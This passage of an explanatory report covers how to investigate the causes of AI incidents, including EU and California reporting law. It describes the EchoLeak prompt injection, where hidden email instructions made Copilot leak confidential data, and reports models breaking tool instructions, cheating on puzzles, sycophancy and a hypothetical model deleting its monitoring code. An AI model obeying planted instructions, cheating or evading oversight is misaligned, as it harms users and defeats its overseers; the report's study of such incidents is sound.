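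A fault in another part of the system can look like a mistake by the model. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. When the order service limits the number of requests, the agent can't see the orders and gives generic advice. Someone who saw only the answer might conclude that the model had ignored the customer's order history, but the tool log would show that the model never received it.

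EchoLeak, a vulnerability researchers discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is harder to explain. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues identify the email as a contextual factor and the failure to filter inputs and outputs as a system factor, but they can't say what went wrong in the model. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised the commands as malicious and complied anyway. Marking untrusted text more clearly might fix the first fault but probably not the second. Microsoft has patched the vulnerability, but the public advisories don't contain the logs and reasoning that could show which fault occurred.

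If the records are complete, an investigator can change one part of the system at a time, but this can mislead if two parts cause the problem together. Suppose a company changes its model and its system prompt on the same day, and replaying one question gives these error rates.

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 2% |
| New model | 3% | 40% |

The new model would look harmless if tested with the old prompt, and so would the new prompt if tested with the old model. Yet both changes are but-for causes of most of the errors, because reversing either one would remove them. OpenAI suspected that a similar combination of changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, was behind GPT-4o's sycophancy. The number of combinations doubles with each additional changed part, so testing them all for five parts would take 32 sets of runs.

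### Remedies and recurrence

An investigator should prefer causes that somebody can change. The word "capital" probably helped to cause the answer "Sydney", but forbidding questions about capitals would not be a sensible fix. Experimenting with the prompt sometimes reveals both the cause and a remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro had instructions to use only one tool, and broke them when that tool was corrupted. The behaviour looked like deliberate deception, but it disappeared when the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed.

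Estimating how often an incident will recur is harder, because it depends on what other users do. Replaying the original prompt gives the error rate for that prompt only. The investigator also has to find out which other prompts trigger the same behaviour and how common they are. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated on puzzles, and changing the prompt did little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human. This suggests that the model cheats much less when there is an opponent to harm, which makes the behaviour less worrying than the puzzle results alone would imply.

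### Convincing a sceptic

People have good reason to doubt a report that a model caused harm on purpose. Many alarming behaviours have turned out to have benign explanations, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that sensational stories about AI make later warnings less credible. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model evaded oversight deliberately, and an experiment then gives a result that is four times as likely if the evasion was deliberate as if it was not. The observer should raise the estimate to about 17%. Two more results of the same strength would raise it to 77% if all three were independent. Three readings of the same chain of thought are not independent, so they would raise it less.

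Developers also have an interest in the outcome. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share some findings and may not use the best methods of causal analysis. An outsider will find an explanation more convincing if the investigators wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, report the ones that failed, and let someone else repeat the decisive test. Repeating the test requires records and access that outsiders usually lack.

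### What the law requires

One of the two duties to report serious incidents in the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

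This causal link runs from the AI system to the harm. A hospital's supplier could establish that a false answer led to a patient's injury without knowing why the model gave it. "Reasonable likelihood" is a threshold for reporting, not a standard for judging an explanation.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for language models because a quick change to the prompt or the weights could destroy the only setup in which the error occurs.

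The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has space for a causal account. The first description should include the "likely causality", and the final report should cover possible root causes or causative factors. The form sets no standard of proof. It has fields for a lot number and a firmware version, but none for the prompt, the transcript or the sampler settings.

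Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable in July. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules on which systems count as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 73, but until those rules apply, it is unclear which systems the duty could cover.

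The other EU duty already applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, a category meant for the most capable models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these developers can follow a voluntary code or demonstrate compliance another way, and that the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The code comes closest to requiring an answer to the kind of question someone might ask about "Sydney", because developers who sign it commit to a root cause analysis of the incident, describing the outputs that led to it and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs.

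Developers need only report to the best of their knowledge. They can leave the analysis out of the initial report, and the final report is due within 60 days after they resolve the incident. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these incidents, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) notes that the form's fields follow the code. Neither duty would cover a model naming the wrong capital if nobody was harmed.

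California's Senate Bill 53 requires much less explanation. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but it need not explain why the model acted as it did.

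The cause can still determine whether the law applies. One kind of critical safety incident is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. This part of the definition might apply if the model was trying to deceive its developer, but not if it mistook the code for a source of delay. The developer therefore has to judge the cause before deciding whether to report the incident, and the law doesn't specify a method for doing so.

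Some incidents fall outside California's AI safety law. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover a hack involving OpenAI. Reports made under the law are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will mostly see the anonymised yearly summaries that begin in 2027.

These rules may become stricter. Moses reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on wider incident reporting and on auditors who work inside AI companies. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

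### How the five approaches compare

The table rates each approach on what it can contribute to an investigation.

| Need | Activation patching | Attribution graphs | Actual causation | Contrastive explanation | Prompt experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish what happened | No: it starts from a known prompt | No: each graph starts from a known prompt | No: it takes the events as given | Partly: it makes people state what they expected | Partly: restarting at different turns finds when the action became likely |
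| Replay it | Partly: one run gives exact logits, but it needs the weights | Partly: it needs the weights and a trained stand-in | No: it defines a test but doesn't run one | Partly: it needs records of a second case too | Yes: querying the same version with the full input is enough |
| Separate the model from its surroundings | Partly: it finds where a document affects the network, but not faults outside it | Partly: it can trace an output to words in a document or system prompt | Partly: it shows what to hold fixed when parts back each other up | Yes: a case that differs in one part isolates that part | Yes: someone can remove or restore one input at a time |
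| Point to a remedy | Partly: a backup may replace a disabled component | Partly: suppressing a feature may have side effects | Partly: it can reveal that a repair needs two changes | Yes: the comparison can be with something the developer could change | Yes: an edit that removes the error may itself be a remedy |
| Estimate recurrence | No: a swap measures one run | No: a graph covers one prompt | No: it concerns one event | No: two cases don't give a rate | Yes: repeated runs on varied prompts give rates |
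| Convince a sceptic | Partly: others can repeat the swap, but may dispute its meaning | Partly: the steps are readable, but labels can be wrong | Partly: it exposes assumptions without settling them | Partly: someone may have picked a convenient comparison | Mostly: outsiders can repeat it, but motives may remain unclear |

Prompt experiments are the best place to start, especially since tools for reading activations didn't improve predictions of the experiments' results in CHIVE's test. Prompt experiments are less useful when no edit isolates the suspected cause, or when the developer needs to know which part of the network to repair. Formal theories and contrastive explanation add almost no work, because they mainly help investigators choose which experiments to run and avoid misreading the results.

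### The Sydney answer as an investigation report

Like the Australia pair, the following case file is invented. The service saved both transcripts, the model version and the temperature, but not the random draws. The investigator has the weights and has run the swaps proposed earlier, including the one that takes a head's output from a prompt about Turkey and the Hagia Sophia.

A finding is "established" if the records or an exact replay show it directly. It is "supported" if the evidence favours it but leaves another possibility open, and "conjectured" if nobody has tested it.

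| Finding | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered "Sydney" to the longer prompt and "Canberra" to the shorter one | Established | Both transcripts |
| No system prompt, document, tool or change of version contributed | Established | The logs contain only the user's words, and one version gave both answers |
| The Opera House phrase raised the probability of "Sydney" from 0.2 to 0.6 | Established | Exact logits for both prompts |
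| This user would have seen "Canberra" without the phrase | Supported | The probability is at least 2/3 if the random draw stays the same, but the draw is lost |
| Replacing one head's output at "is" lowers Sydney's lead by 0.9 | Established | An exact swap |
| That head carries the landmark's city | Supported | Its output from the prompt about Turkey made "Istanbul" more likely |
| The model's weak knowledge of the capital contributed | Supported | "Sydney" has a probability of 0.2 even without the phrase |
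| The training text linked Australia with Sydney too often | Conjectured | Nobody has examined the training data |
| Landmarks cause the same error for other countries | Conjectured | Nobody has measured the error rates |

The finding about what the head carries needs another test, because Istanbul is also Turkey's most famous city, and the head might favour the most famous city in whichever country the prompt mentions. The investigator could take the head's output from a prompt about Australia and Flinders Street Station, which is in Melbourne. If the head carries the landmark's city, "Melbourne" should become more likely. If it favours the most famous city, "Sydney" should keep its advantage.

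To estimate how often the error will recur, suppose users ask for Australia's capital 1,000 times a month and mention the Opera House in 20 of those questions. At the measured rates, the model gives 12 false answers to the questions with the phrase and 196 to the rest. Removing the phrase's effect would prevent only 8 of these 208 errors. If the developer instead improved the model's knowledge until the logit for "Sydney" was 5.0 below the logit for "Canberra" in questions without the phrase, about 7 errors would remain, even if the phrase still had its full effect.

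The investigator should therefore tell the user that the Opera House phrase made the false answer much more likely, and advise the developer to improve the model's knowledge of the capital. Disabling the head would be a poor fix because it would leave most of the errors and might damage other answers. After any retraining, the developer should rerun both prompts and ask about other capitals with and without mentioning a landmark.
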